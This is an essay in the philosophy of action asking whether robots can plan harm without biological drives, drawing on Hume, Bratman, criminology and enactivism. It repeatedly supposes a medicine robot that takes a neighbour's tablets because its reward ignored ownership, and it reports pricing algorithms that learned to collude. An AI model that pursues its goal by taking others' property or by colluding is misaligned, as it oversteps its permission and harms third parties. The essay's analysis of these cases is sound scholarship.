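# Do machines need biological drives to have goals, and can they do harm without them?

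## What are drives, goals and intentions, and what is the argument about robots and crime?

People usually explain a crime by what the criminal wanted. Common motives include money, revenge, sex and fear, and many of these seem to depend on having a body. A robot does not get hungry or frightened, and it has no children to feed. Some people conclude that a robot cannot want anything, so it might injure someone through a malfunction but could never plan to. Whether they are right is mainly a question for the philosophy of mind and action, though biology, criminology and law also bear on it.

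Suppose a household robot's only task is to keep a medicine cabinet stocked. The blood-pressure tablets run out when the pharmacy is shut. The robot works out that the neighbour keeps a box of the same tablets in her bathroom and leaves her back door unlocked, so it could take them. Researchers already work on machines of roughly this kind. *The Dilemma of Decision-Making in the Real World* (Benali and Caleb-Solly, 2024) describes a scenario in which a person sends a robot for medicine and the robot finds several boxes where it expected one. It stops, asks for help and then hands over the right box. The household robot faces a similar practical problem, except that one of its options is to take somebody else's property.

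If it takes the tablets, has it planned a theft? The argument that it cannot have done so runs like this:

1. Planning harm requires a motive.
2. Motives come from biological desire.
3. A robot has no biological desires.
4. So a robot cannot plan harm.

People seldom state this argument in full, but its parts are common. In Lawyers Weekly's *Can robots commit crimes?*, a lawyer wondered whether a robot would ever have a motive to commit a crime, but noted that the legal test is intent, not motive. An essay from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that robots are not moral agents because human desires and intentions set people apart from them.

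The argument is valid, which means only that its conclusion must be true if its premises are all true. If the robot planned to harm the neighbour, it would have a motive by premise 1, and that motive would come from a biological desire by premise 2, which premise 3 rules out. Anyone who thinks a robot could plan harm must therefore reject at least one premise. A false premise would defeat this argument, but robots might still be unable to plan harm for some other reason.

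The argument is valid only if its premises are read strictly. The biological desire must be the robot's own. The robot has its task because somebody in the house has high blood pressure and wants to stay alive, and if that person's desire could give the robot a motive, the conclusion would not follow. Premises 1 and 2 must also hold for anything that could possibly plan, not just for the people and animals that exist, because the conclusion is about what a robot *cannot* do.

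### Drives, desires and goals

A drive is a state that pushes an organism to meet a bodily need and fades once the organism has met it. For example, a rat that has gone a day without food will search for it, put up with discomfort to reach it, and stop once it has eaten enough. Biologists connect drives with homeostasis, the process of keeping internal conditions such as temperature or energy within limits.

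The American psychologist Clark Hull built a general theory of behaviour on this idea in 1943. In his drive-reduction theory, a bodily need produces a drive, the drive makes the animal active, and whatever the animal did just before the drive fell becomes a habit. Hull expressed the strength of a tendency to act, E, as D × H, where D is the drive and H is the strength of the habit. A rat that last ate twenty-two hours ago should therefore run to food more readily than an equally practised rat that ate three hours ago. Because drive and habit are multiplied, a creature with no drive does nothing, however much it has learned. Applying the formula to a robot with a D of zero gives a conclusion close to that of the argument above.

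Psychologists moved beyond the theory partly because animals kept acting when no bodily need was pressing. Rhesus monkeys in Harry Harlow's laboratory repeatedly took mechanical puzzles apart with no food on offer, apparently out of something like curiosity. Hungry rats will also work for saccharin, which tastes sweet but supplies no energy, so a reward can motivate them without reducing their need for food. Hull himself later added a term for incentive to his equation. These findings show that a particular behaviour can have a purpose without a bodily deficit behind it, but not that a creature without any needs would act, since the monkeys and rats all had plenty of them.

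Desire is a wider notion than drive. A desire is a state that disposes its holder to bring something about, and philosophers disagree over whether the holder must also feel it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Someone who wants tea will put the kettle on, or go to a café if the kettle is broken. She will probably also find the thought of tea pleasant, but on this theory the pleasure is a side effect. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, likewise describes an account that defines desire by how it works with belief to produce action, not by any particular feeling.

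The action-based theory of desire has rivals, and the choice among them matters a good deal for premise 3. Galen Strawson ties desire to pleasure and displeasure, and holds that nothing can desire without being conscious. If he is right, a robot that feels nothing has no desires, biological or otherwise. Timothy Schroeder instead identifies desire with a form of reward-based learning, so a creature unable to move or feel could still have desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this is hard to accept. The action-based theory also has trouble with the case of a nervous tennis player who believes that a certain serve will produce a double fault. He may serve that way even though he plainly doesn't want to double fault.

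In *To function in the real world, AI needs motivation*, the computational neuroscientist Gaurav Suri argues that conscious feeling may accompany motivated action without causing it, contrary to the everyday view that we look for food because we feel hungry. He cites the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. When hungry, it becomes more willing to cross an unpleasant barrier to reach food, yet it is hard to believe that it has anything like the human experience of feeling motivated. Suri concludes that machines might also be motivated without the feeling. The worm is good evidence that motivation doesn't require rich conscious feeling, but it is no evidence that motivation can exist without bodily need, since the worm is motivated by hunger.

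Goal is the least demanding of these terms. It means an outcome towards which a system adjusts its behaviour when circumstances change. A thermostat set to 20 degrees has a goal in this sense, because it runs the heating for longer if someone opens a window. It has no drive, since it regulates the room's temperature rather than its own and gains nothing from the warmth. Theories of what makes a goal genuine differ on whether such a device has one in any serious sense, but the minimal definition is enough to describe what it does.

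A chess program also has no drives, but it adjusts its behaviour in much more varied ways. It changes its plan in response to its opponent's moves, while its play continues to tend towards checkmate. Checkmate is its final goal, which it pursues for its own sake. Winning the opponent's queen is an instrumental goal, which the program pursues only because it helps towards checkmate and drops as soon as a quicker checkmate appears.

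Robin K. Hill, a computer scientist at the University of Wyoming, argues in Communications of the ACM that computers have goals but no desires. In her view, AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, does not want to win. Programmers give computers their goals, so what looks like a machine exercising its will is the product of an earlier human will. She goes through the parts of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, and finds several places where a goal could be located but none for an act of wanting that would produce one. But a similar search through a wiring diagram of the brain would find cells and connections, and no separate act of wanting either. If we still accept that people want things, it is unclear why the same result should show that machines don't.

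*Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, published in The Gradient, takes the contrary view that future robots will act on internal states similar to beliefs, desires and values, which they can partly revise for themselves. This is an assumption, and the case for it depends on how closely those states would resemble beliefs, desires and values.

A burglar who owes money decides to break into a house on Friday night and steal the jewellery. Getting the jewellery is his goal. His intention is his commitment to the plan, which settles what he will do on Friday and guides the smaller choices that follow. His motive is the reason he formed the intention, in this case the debt, though it might have been greed or a grudge against the owner. He may also be hungry, but nothing in this description requires it. *Intention in Action* explains that in English law, burglary can consist of entering a building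 as a trespasser with the intent to commit a further offence, and the burglar is guilty even if he never commits that offence.

### What Hume's claim supports

The idea that a motive needs a desire behind it goes back mainly to the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Reasoning, he says, either traces relations between ideas, as in mathematics, or discovers what causes what. When a merchant adds up his accounts, the total affects what he does only because he wants to pay his debts and go to market. Similarly, learning that a cause and an effect are connected gives me no reason to act if I care about neither. Reason can work out how to reach a goal, but the motive to pursue it has to come from what Hume calls a passion, a word he uses for desires and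 emotions of every sort.

Hume concludes that since reason supplies no ends, no end is contrary to reason in itself, not even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger. He argues that a desire is unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief or when the means chosen to satisfy it will not work.

The medicine robot won't act on the information that the neighbour's tablets would fill the cabinet if nothing makes it favour a full cabinet over an empty one. Hume's argument establishes only that something must make the full cabinet the outcome to bring about, and it doesn't depend on where the concern for that outcome came from.

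Hume's own list of passions includes more than appetites. He writes that when somebody injures him, resentment makes him want that person's punishment "independent of all considerations of pleasure and advantage to myself". Elsewhere in the *Treatise* he lists the desire to punish enemies and the desire for friends to be happy alongside hunger and lust. He also recognises calm desires, which people mistake for reason because they stir little emotion and are apparent mostly from what we do.

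A defender of premise 2 can answer that Hume calls some of these passions instincts implanted in our nature, which makes them biological. But "biological" has a broad and a narrow meaning. In the broad sense, it covers any desire that a living, evolved creature has. Every human motive then comes from biological desire almost by definition, and the premise gives no reason to think that a machine couldn't get a motive from some other source. In the narrow sense, a biological desire serves a bodily need, as a drive does. This makes the premise a substantive claim, but it looks doubtful even for human beings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who wants his ice hockey team to win for its own sake, and nobody is born wanting that. The argument about robots is persuasive because it shifts from the broad meaning, which makes premise 2 easy to accept, to the narrow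 one, which would let the premise rule out some sources of motivation.

So premise 2 needs support that Hume does not give. That support might be evidence that bodily needs underlie human wrongdoing, or an argument that only living things can have goals.

Some philosophers reject even Hume's claim that motives require desires. John McDowell and T. M. Scanlon hold that judging something to be good, or to be what one has reason to do, can move a person without a prior desire. If they are right, premise 2 is even weaker. PhilPapers' *desire and motivation* notes that many of their opponents use "desire" as a technical term for any mental state that motivates. In that sense, it is nearly a truism that motives require desires, and it would be hard to deny that a robot had desires if an internal state played the motivating role, unless that state didn't count as mental.

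### Bratman on intention

A motive explains why someone would do something, but planning to do it also takes an intention. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Michael Bratman (1984) argues that intention is a distinct state of mind that cannot be reduced to desires and beliefs. His evidence is that desires and intentions follow different rules. I can rationally want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper today, even if I know there is not time for both, but it would be irrational to intend to do both.

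An intention has three marks: it sets problems about means, it rules out incompatible options, and the agent holds to it while carrying it out. Bratman illustrates these in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) with his own flight home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. Once he intends to take the flight, he must work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. He already plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, which rules out the afternoon limousine, so he weighs cost against speed only between a cab and a bus after the meeting. Unless something relevant changes, he does not keep reconsidering whether to fly on Sunday, and when the time comes he goes.

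People who come to believe that they can't do what they intended rationally ought to reconsider. It is less clear whether they should reconsider after a smaller surprise. For example, someone who has chosen the theatre over a piano concert may find that the tickets cost more than she expected, but reconsidering would take time and might upset her other arrangements. Bratman thinks it can be reasonable for her to go ahead even if she would have changed her mind on reflection. Creatures with limited time and a need to coordinate with others do better if they habitually keep to their plans in such cases.

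None of the three marks involves hunger or any other bodily state. Suppose the medicine robot decides to fetch the neighbour's tablets. It looks for a time when she is out, turns down a household errand that would clash with the trip, and does not reconsider the decision at every step. This is the outward pattern that Bratman describes, though it may not be enough for real intention. Bratman assumes that practical rationality is fundamentally about satisfying rational desires, so his planner needs desires of some kind.

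In 1990 the computer scientists Cohen and Levesque turned the account into a formal logic for artificial agents, based on the idea of a persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal when it aims at something it believes is not yet true, and will not give up the aim until it believes either that it has succeeded or that it never will. Under this basic definition, the agent is more stubborn than Bratman's traveller, because it would not drop its goal just because the ticket price rose.

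Cohen and Levesque also kept the principle that an agent need not intend every side effect it expects, which matters for what "planning harm" means in premise 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) discusses a man who is paid to pump water into the cistern of a house. He learns that the water is poisoned and carries on pumping. He intends to pump water, his motive is his pay, and he has no wish for anyone to die, yet he poisons the household intentionally. A plan can therefore include harm even if the planner has no motive for the harm itself. If premise 1 means that planning harm requires a motive *for harm*, the man at the pump is a counterexample. The premise is much easier to accept if it means only that a planner must have some motive or other. It then also covers a robot that aims at a full cabinet and leaves the neighbour without her tablets.

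### What might stand behind a robot's goal

Engineers can give a robot a goal in several ways, the simplest of which is to write it down. *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a planning program that has a robot collect medicine from a pharmacy and a supplement from a supply room, then deliver both to a patient. The program has a list of possible actions and can choose one, such as delivery, only when all the conditions for it hold. If the robot has picked up the wrong medicine, the plan branches into steps that correct the mistake. Every movement lowers a number that stands for battery charge, and the program may choose a movement only if enough charge would remain to reach the nearest charger. Unlike hunger, which pushes a rat towards food, this rule only forbids certain moves.

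Another way is to let the robot learn. The engineers write a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, such as one point for each day that ends with a full cabinet. During training, often in simulation, the program tries out actions while an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers to make the choices that led to high scores more likely. The result is a trained policy, a rule that chooses the robot's next action based on its sensor readings. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …, where each r is the score for one step.

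The "reward" is a score that the training algorithm uses, and a high score does not imply any pleasure. The finished policy can run with no reward function attached, and it does not necessarily pursue the score as its goal. Training selects for behaviour that scored well in the situations that came up, which does not guarantee how the robot will behave in others. In this example, the score does not depend on whose tablets are in the cabinet.

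Most of today's AI agents, which are systems that use tools over many steps to complete a task, work in the third way. They are built around a language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict how text continues, then trained further to follow instructions. Ordinary software runs the model in a loop. The model receives the task in words and writes the next step. The software then carries out that step with a tool, such as a camera or a web browser, and returns the result to the model as more text.

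*RAIDER* (2025) is a system of this sort that checks whether a robot can do what someone has asked. In one example, a user asks for the robot to pick up Adriana's medicine from a counter. There are two medicines, so the agent reports that the request is ambiguous. When the user adds that it is the one closest to the plant, the agent identifies the right one and uses a tool to check that the robot is not already holding something. It then reports that the action is not feasible, because the medicine is 0.6 metres away and the robot can reach only 0.5. The goal came from a typed sentence, and the agent checked whether the robot had the means to achieve it without anything resembling a bodily need. On Hill's view, only the person who typed the sentence wants anything.

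## Does human crime depend on biological desire?

Criminology gives some support to premise 2, the claim that motives come from biological desire. Many criminologists treat crime as a way to get things that almost everybody wants. Young men also commit a disproportionate share of crime, which suggests that biology is a factor.

### Crime as a shortcut to ordinary pleasures

Gottfredson and Hirschi (1990), in *A General Theory of Crime*, returned to an eighteenth-century view that people naturally seek pleasure and avoid pain, and commit crimes when nothing restrains them. Gottfredson and Hirschi define crime as force or fraud "undertaken in pursuit of self-interest", and they think most crimes are quick, easy, exciting and immediately rewarding. A thief, for example, gets a phone this afternoon instead of saving up for it. Nobody needs a special motive to want a phone, so they set out to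 explain why some people steal one and others don't. Dodson (2009), in *Tracing the Evolution of Gottfredson and Hirschi's Concept of Self-Control*, sets out the theory in detail.

Their answer is self-control, which parents instil by watching a child, noticing when it misbehaves and punishing it consistently. Self-control changes little after childhood. People who lack it also tend to smoke, drink, gamble and have accidents, so crime looks like one of several ways to seek immediate pleasure. Dodson cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) in which Travis Pratt and Francis Cullen found that self-control is among the strongest known correlates of crime.

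According to *Are We Wired to Take Risks?*, a textbook chapter on the theory, criminal acts gratify "basic wants and needs". Although this sounds like premise 2, the chapter's example is someone who steals a thing instead of saving up to buy it, and much of what people save up for meets no bodily need. The theory also explains crime mostly by a lack of restraint. If ordinary wants are enough for crime when restraint is weak, a robot's lack of specifically criminal urges shouldn't reassure us, because human offenders lack them too. However, the theory assumes that offenders enjoy ordinary pleasures, and a robot may not enjoy anything.

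Motive has an even smaller part in routine activity theory, which Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed in 1979 to explain why American crime rates had risen after 1960 while people were getting richer. They argued that a crime such as burglary happens when a motivated offender and a suitable target meet in the same place with no capable guardian around. More adults were out at work or college during the day, which left houses empty, and the houses contained more goods that were valuable and light enough to carry. The theory requires an offender with a motive, as premise 1 does, but it takes the supply of such offenders for granted and leaves open where the motive comes from. The other two conditions would apply unchanged to the medicine robot, since the neighbour is out and her back door is unlocked.

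The pattern of offending by age and sex suggests a biological cause more directly. Offending rises steeply in adolescence, peaks in the late teens or early twenties, and then falls. Men make up about nine in ten homicide suspects worldwide, according to the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime. In 1983 Hirschi and Gottfredson argued that the age curve has had much the same shape in different countries and centuries, and that no social condition they knew of could account for it. Because offending starts around puberty and is much more common in men, it could well be hormonal, and some writers go further and trace it to an evolved instinct for dominance.

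There are social explanations too. Teenagers spend more time with other teenagers and less with anyone who supervises them, and most have no job or marriage to lose. Tittle, in *Theoretical Developments in Criminology*, separates theories of how offending changes over a lifetime from theories of why individuals differ. These are different questions, because an explanation of why a man commits fewer burglaries at forty than at eighteen doesn't have to explain why he wanted the jewellery at either age.

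### Testosterone and aggression

If a hormone explains the pattern, testosterone is the obvious candidate. In 2001, Angela Book, Katherine Starzyk and Vernon Quinsey pooled 45 studies and found an average correlation of 0.14 between testosterone and aggression. In 2005, John Archer, Nicola Graham-Kevan and Michelle Davies reanalyzed the same literature, removed studies that they thought unsuitable, corrected errors, and got 0.08. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes with variation in the other, so testosterone accounts for about 2% of the differences in aggression between people by the first estimate and less than 1% by the second.

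*Testosterone and Human Aggression* (2018) describes a 1971 study of 18 young men that found a correlation of 0.49 between testosterone and aggressive feelings. Later studies with 100 to 250 participants found no association between usual testosterone levels and self-reported aggression. A sample of 18 can easily produce a large correlation by chance, so the later results deserve more weight.

Even a reliable correlation wouldn't show that testosterone causes aggression, because the influence can also run the other way. *Stress, hypothalamic-pituitary-adrenal axis, hypothalamic-pituitary-gonadal axis, and aggression* points out that confrontations and competitions briefly raise testosterone. Researchers can test for causation by giving some people the hormone and others a placebo. *Anabolic-androgenic steroid administration increases self-reported aggression in healthy males* combines randomised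 trials of this kind and finds an overall increase in self-reported aggression. The results of individual trials vary. One with 114 men found no overall effect of testosterone on aggressive behaviour in a laboratory game. In a Finnish trial with 27 men, those who took the placebo reported more anger and irritability than those who took testosterone, perhaps because they expected a steroid to make them angry.

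In *Is testosterone linked to human aggression?*, Geniole, Bird and colleagues report that experiments removing and then replacing testosterone show that it drives aggression in some species, but that the causal evidence in humans is mostly missing or inconsistent. Testosterone is also a poor fit for the fall in offending with age. It declines only slowly in men from about the age of thirty, by which time most young offenders have already stopped. And much crime, such as forgery, isn't aggressive.

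The hormone evidence therefore supports only the modest claim that the body has some influence on how readily people become aggressive, which is much weaker than Premise 2.

### Becker's calculation

The economist Gary Becker's theory of crime does not rely on biological drives. By his own account, the idea came to him when he was late for a student's oral examination and had to decide whether to park illegally. He weighed the chance and cost of a ticket against the time he would save, and took the risk. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), he argued that criminals make the same kind of calculation and offend when the expected gain is greater than the expected penalty.

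Suppose a burglary brings in 100 and the penalty for it is equivalent to losing 300. If G is the gain, F the penalty and p the chance of getting caught, and the burglar keeps the gain either way, the expected value is

G − p × F.

With a 20% chance of getting caught, the expected gain is 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 40, so the burglary is worth it. With a 40% chance, it is 100 − 0.4 × 300 = −20, so the burglary is not worth it. The expected gain is zero when the chance is one in three.

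This simple version assumes that the burglar cares only about the average result. Becker's full formula is

EU = p × U(Y − F) + (1 − p) × U(Y),

where Y is the income from the offence and U measures how much the person values each outcome. A person who dreads prison might refuse the burglary even at 20%, and one who enjoys risk might go ahead at 40%. All such differences in taste go into U. Becker thought that criminals need not differ from other people in their basic motivation, because differences in what they stand to gain and lose could be enough.

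The formula doesn't specify where U comes from. It might reflect hunger or greed, or an engineer might have typed it in. If the medicine robot assigns 100 to a full cabinet and minus 300 to discovery, it will take the tablets when the risk of discovery is 20% and leave them when it is 40%, just as the burglar would.

Becker's model shows that once a person's values are given, whether a crime is worthwhile can be calculated without any reference to the body. It doesn't show that nonliving things can have preferences. The formula describes what somebody with certain preferences would choose, and it would describe this equally well if only living things could have preferences. Economists routinely leave out the causes of people's tastes without denying that tastes have causes.

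The formula also leaves out self-control. *Enduring Individual Differences and Rational Choice Theories of Crime* reports a study that measured self-control alongside the perceived costs and benefits of an offence, and found substantial evidence that self-control plays a role. Someone with little self-control may see the 100 clearly and hardly think about the 300. A machine that applied the formula correctly would not have this failing, so it might be more cautious than a human burglar when the penalty is high and more consistent when the penalty is low.

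### Killing for pay, under orders and for a company

Crimes in which the offender has nothing personal against the victim, such as contract killings, are the hard cases for the view that crime depends on biological desire. In *The British Hitman* (2014), Donal MacIntyre, David Wilson and colleagues collected 27 British cases of contract killing from 1974 to 2013. The average fee was about £15,000, and one killer, a fifteen-year-old boy, was paid £200. The person who pays often has an ordinary motive, such as jealousy or an inheritance. The killer may never have met the victim and wants the death only for the fee.

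Herbert Kelman and Lee Hamilton use the term "crimes of obedience" for illegal acts that people carry out because someone in authority tells them to. Their main example is the massacre at My Lai in 1968, when American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed Vietnamese villagers. Lieutenant William Calley said at his trial that he had followed orders. Obedience was probably not the only motive, since his company had recently lost men to mines and some soldiers wanted revenge.

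In Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s, volunteers had no reason to take revenge on the man they were told to hurt. An experimenter told them to give him increasingly strong electric shocks whenever he made a mistake in a memory test. The shocks were fake, but most volunteers apparently believed they were real. In the best-known version, 26 out of 40 continued to the last switch, marked 450 volts. Many sweated, trembled and begged to stop, so their bodies were, if anything, pushing them to refuse. Psychologists still disagree about why they carried on, and one suggestion is that they believed in the experiment's scientific purpose.

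In corporate crime, the goal can belong to an organisation, which has no biological desires of its own, although everyone who works for it does. Engineers at Volkswagen wrote software that detected when a diesel car was being tested for emissions and reduced its pollution only during the test. Volkswagen's goal was to sell diesel cars that could not otherwise meet American limits. The company pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017.

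Criminologists have argued over whether such crimes fit the general pattern. Hirschi and Gottfredson used arrest figures for fraud and forgery to claim that white-collar offenders resemble other offenders in age and sex. Steffensmeier objected in *On the Causes of “White-Collar” Crime* that the typical person arrested for these offences had not committed them through a job, and that the age and sex pattern for these offences differed from that of most ordinary crime. Hirschi and Gottfredson (1989) replied in *Significance of White-Collar Crime for a General Theory of Crime* that the correlates are the same and that crimes in general are simple acts that bring immediate pleasure. If Steffensmeier is right about who gets arrested, the figures are weak evidence about executives either way. A scheme like Volkswagen's, which took years and much engineering, is also hard to describe as a simple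 act.

A defender of premise 2 can still trace all these crimes back to the body. The hired killer wants money for food, rent or drink. The soldier wants his group's approval, and an ancestor expelled from his group would probably have died. The engineer wants to keep his salary. All of this may be true, but evidence that human motives usually come from the body doesn't show that motives have to come from it, which is what premise 2 requires. Criminologists have only studied offenders with bodies, so their records can't show what a planner without one would do.

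The comparison is a little unfair, since hunger explains why someone steals bread and having a mother doesn't. The defender's best point is that the motive for a crime might disappear along with the appetites. A killer who works for a fee need not think about food while planning the murder, but the fee might no longer attract him if he stopped caring about anything it could buy. Nobody can run that experiment, and the closest substitute is to study people whose emotions are unusually weak.

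### People with reduced emotion

Nerantzi (2025), in *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*, calls psychopaths "amoral calculators", people who can work out how to get what they want but feel little guilt, remorse or compassion. She quotes Jack Henry Abbott, a diagnosed psychopath with a long criminal record, who wrote that he knew a whole range of emotions only through words, reading and imagination. In one study she describes, researchers asked psychopaths why it is wrong to hit a child to make her cry, and some answered that it isn't socially acceptable. Psychopaths often understand other people's feelings well enough to exploit them, but lack the tendency to share those feelings.

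Weak emotion of this sort is associated with calculated harm. Michael Woodworth and Stephen Porter (2002), in *In Cold Blood*, examined the files of 125 men in Canadian prisons for homicide. They classed 93% of the killings by psychopaths as mainly instrumental, meaning that the killer wanted to gain something such as money or sex, compared with 48% of the killings by other men. Because all the men had killed someone, the figures don't show how likely a psychopath is to kill. They do suggest that people don't need guilt or sympathy to plan a murder, and those emotions seem to hold people back.

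But psychopaths still want things. Robert Hare's checklist, the standard test for psychopathy, includes a need for stimulation, sexual promiscuity and living off other people. It also includes impulsiveness and a lack of realistic long-term plans. Nerantzi therefore separates clinical psychopaths from "subclinical" ones, who are cold and manipulative but not erratic, and who may do well in a field like finance. She compares the subclinical type both to the perfectly rational, self-interested person of economic theory and to AI agents that choose whatever action best achieves their assigned goal. The comparison works for the lack of guilt, but it doesn't help to show that a planner can do without desire, because the subclinical psychopath in finance presumably wants money.

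The case of Elliot, a patient of the neurologist Antonio Damasio, seems to support the opposite view. Elliot had been a successful businessman until a brain tumour damaged his frontal lobes. After surgeons removed the tumour, he remained intelligent but was emotionally flat and could hardly make a decision, even about trivial things. He also took foolish risks and lost his savings in a business venture. In Damasio's tests, Elliot could think of ways to reach a goal and predict the result of each, but said he still wouldn't know what to do. Damasio suspected that Elliot's cold reasoning kept him from giving different options different values and, in a phrase that Nerantzi quotes, "made his decision-making landscape hopelessly flat".

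Damasio and his colleagues at the University of Iowa, led by Antoine Bechara, designed a card game to study this problem in the laboratory. In the Iowa Gambling Task, which they published in 1994, a player starts with $2,000 in play money and turns over cards from four decks. The player wins money on every card but also loses money on some. The player doesn't know how the decks differ or that the game will end after 100 cards.

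| Deck | Win per card | Losses in every ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, adding up to $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five, adding up to $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players tried all four decks and gradually moved to C and D. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, kept returning to A and B. In a 1997 follow-up, the researchers measured how much the players' skin sweated. The ten healthy players began to sweat more before reaching for a bad deck, and started avoiding those decks, before they could say what was wrong with them. The six patients showed no such reaction. Three of them eventually worked out which decks were bad but still chose badly. Damasio explains these results with the somatic marker hypothesis, which holds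 that bodily reactions mark options as good or bad and so steer the choice before reasoning has finished.

The main criticism is that healthy players may consciously understand the game. Tiago Maia and James McClelland repeated the experiment in 2004 with more detailed questions and found that players who chose well could usually say which decks were better, so their choices could be explained without an unconscious bodily signal. Bechara and Damasio replied that knowledge and bodily signals can work together, and that without the signals it is hard to explain why some patients knew which decks were better and still chose badly.

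Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah raised a different problem in 2005. The first few cards in decks A and B carry only wins, so players learn to prefer those decks and then have to reverse that preference. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, patients with the same kind of brain damage did about as well as healthy people. The patients may have struggled in the original game because they had trouble changing their minds, rather than because they couldn't feel that an option was bad.

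Even if Damasio is right, a robot without emotions need not be as helpless as Elliot, so its lack of emotions doesn't make it harmless. On Damasio's account, Elliot struggled to decide because his options had all come to look alike. But if the medicine robot scores a full cabinet at one point and an empty one at zero, its options differ in value. Elliot's case supports Hume's claim that reasoning alone won't settle what to do, and suggests that people rely heavily on emotion to decide. It is poor evidence that biological drives in particular are needed, since Elliot presumably still got hungry and tired, and that didn't help him decide.

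### Criminology without motive

Some criminologists propose studying machines without looking for a motive. In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) argues that criminologists should study AI agents as participants in society, not only as tools for researchers or criminals. He notes that on the standard philosophical view, agency requires mental states such as beliefs and desires, so AI agents have no agency. He prefers a view on which agency is a matter of degree and depends on whether a system interacts with its surroundings, acts with some independence and adapts. He can then study how AI agents affect the people and systems around them without assuming that they are conscious or intend anything.

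Campedelli describes two ways groups of AI agents could break the law. In the first, which he calls malicious alignment, people build the agents for a criminal purpose. One agent might search social media for vulnerable people, another win their trust, a third get their bank details and a fourth move the money. The people who build the agents have an ordinary human motive, so the agents don't need one.

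Campedelli calls the second "unplanned emergent deviance", in which agents built for legitimate purposes produce an unlawful result by interacting. His examples include pricing algorithms in the German petrol market that learned to keep prices high without being told to collude. Nobody has to want the harm for this to happen, so it doesn't depend on a biological desire for it. But because this kind of deviance is unplanned, someone who believes that robots can malfunction but can't plan harm could accept the example without changing their mind.

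Campedelli doubts that theories of human crime will transfer easily to AI agents. Edwin Sutherland's theory of differential association holds that people learn to break the law from those close to them, much as they learn anything else. Later social learning theorists added that rewards and imitation strengthen the habit. AI agents might also pick up bad behaviour from one another, but through a statistical process, perhaps far faster, and without guilt or empathy to restrain them. Campedelli offers these as preliminary hypotheses for criminologists to investigate.

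Tacconelli proposes a similar shift in focus in *The Rise of Machine Criminology*. Lawyers and philosophers have mostly asked who should be liable when an AI system does something criminal, but he wants to ask what caused the system to do it. He looks for causes in the system's technical configuration, its training environment and its interactions with others. He also suggests that some tendency towards deviance may be unavoidable in complex systems.

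If the medicine robot took the neighbour's tablets, an investigator following this approach would look at a reward function that ignored who owned them, and perhaps at a training simulation in which no neighbour objected. Those facts might explain the theft well, but they wouldn't settle whether the robot had a motive. A criminologist can explain a burglary by the burglar's upbringing and the empty house, even though the burglar also broke in because he owed money.

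## Must a thing be alive, or have needs, to have a goal?

Criminology cannot settle whether a planner needs a body, but some biologists and philosophers think they can. They argue that nothing can be good or bad for a system unless it has to work to keep existing, and that so far only living things do. If they are right, their argument gives premise 2 the support that Hume and the criminologists could not, because it applies to anything that might have a goal, including a robot.

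### From metabolism to the living cell

The philosopher Hans Jonas set out an influential version of this view in *The Phenomenon of Life* in 1966. A stone remains the same stone by keeping the same matter, while a rabbit survives only by replacing its matter, taking in food, water and air and getting rid of waste. Jonas saw both freedom and need in this. The rabbit does not depend on any particular atoms, but it must keep finding new ones or die, so grass matters to it in a way that nothing matters to a stone.

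Jonas used this idea against cybernetics, the study of feedback and control that began in the 1940s. Its founders had called a target-seeking torpedo purposeful. He replied that the torpedo serves the navy's purpose and has none of its own. Unlike a machine, which still exists when it is idle, an organism has to keep going in order to exist. If the medicine robot's battery runs flat, it stands in the hall until someone charges it and then carries on as the same robot, but a rat that has starved can't be revived.

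In *Computers Don’t Actually Do Anything*, the philosopher Alva Noë quotes Jonas's remark that irritability, the capacity to react to a disturbance, is the germ "of having a world". Noë adds that a creature would have no goals or tasks if nothing disturbed it. But reacting to disturbances can't by itself distinguish animals from machines, since a robot vacuum cleaner reacts when it bumps into a chair.

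Metabolism can't be the whole difference either. A candle flame also constantly replaces its matter and goes out when the wax is gone, yet hardly anyone thinks that the wax matters to the flame. In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela offered a way to distinguish a living cell from a flame. They described the cell as autopoietic, or self-producing. Its chemical reactions make the proteins and fats it consists of, including the fats that form its membrane, which keeps the chemicals close enough together for the reactions to continue. A flame melts the wax that fuels it, but it doesn't make the wax or the wick.

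Maturana and Varela at first called living systems purposeless and treated purpose as something an observer adds to the description. Varela changed his mind towards the end of his life, partly because of Jonas. Their early caution was reasonable, because a cell either keeps producing itself or falls apart, and this alone doesn't make one way of staying alive better for the cell than another.

### Why sugar matters to a bacterium

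Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist at the Basque research foundation Ikerbasque, tried to fill this gap in 2005. He works in the enactive approach, which explains thinking as growing out of how living bodies maintain themselves. He argued that a self-producing system must also be adaptive, or able to detect when it is drifting towards breakdown and act to reverse the drift. A bacterium can live at either end of a drop of water, but it swims towards the end with more sugar. Its conditions can be better or worse while it stays alive, and it acts on the difference.

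Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* explains why a cell needs such regulation. A cell has to take in matter and energy to produce itself, but it also has to close itself off to remain a separate thing. It would dissolve if it were completely open and starve if it were completely closed, so it must control what crosses its membrane according to its present needs and what is outside. Sugar is therefore good for the cell and poison is bad for it, without anyone having assigned those values. A thermostat's target is assigned by a householder, who could lower it from 20 degrees to 5 without leaving the thermostat any worse off.

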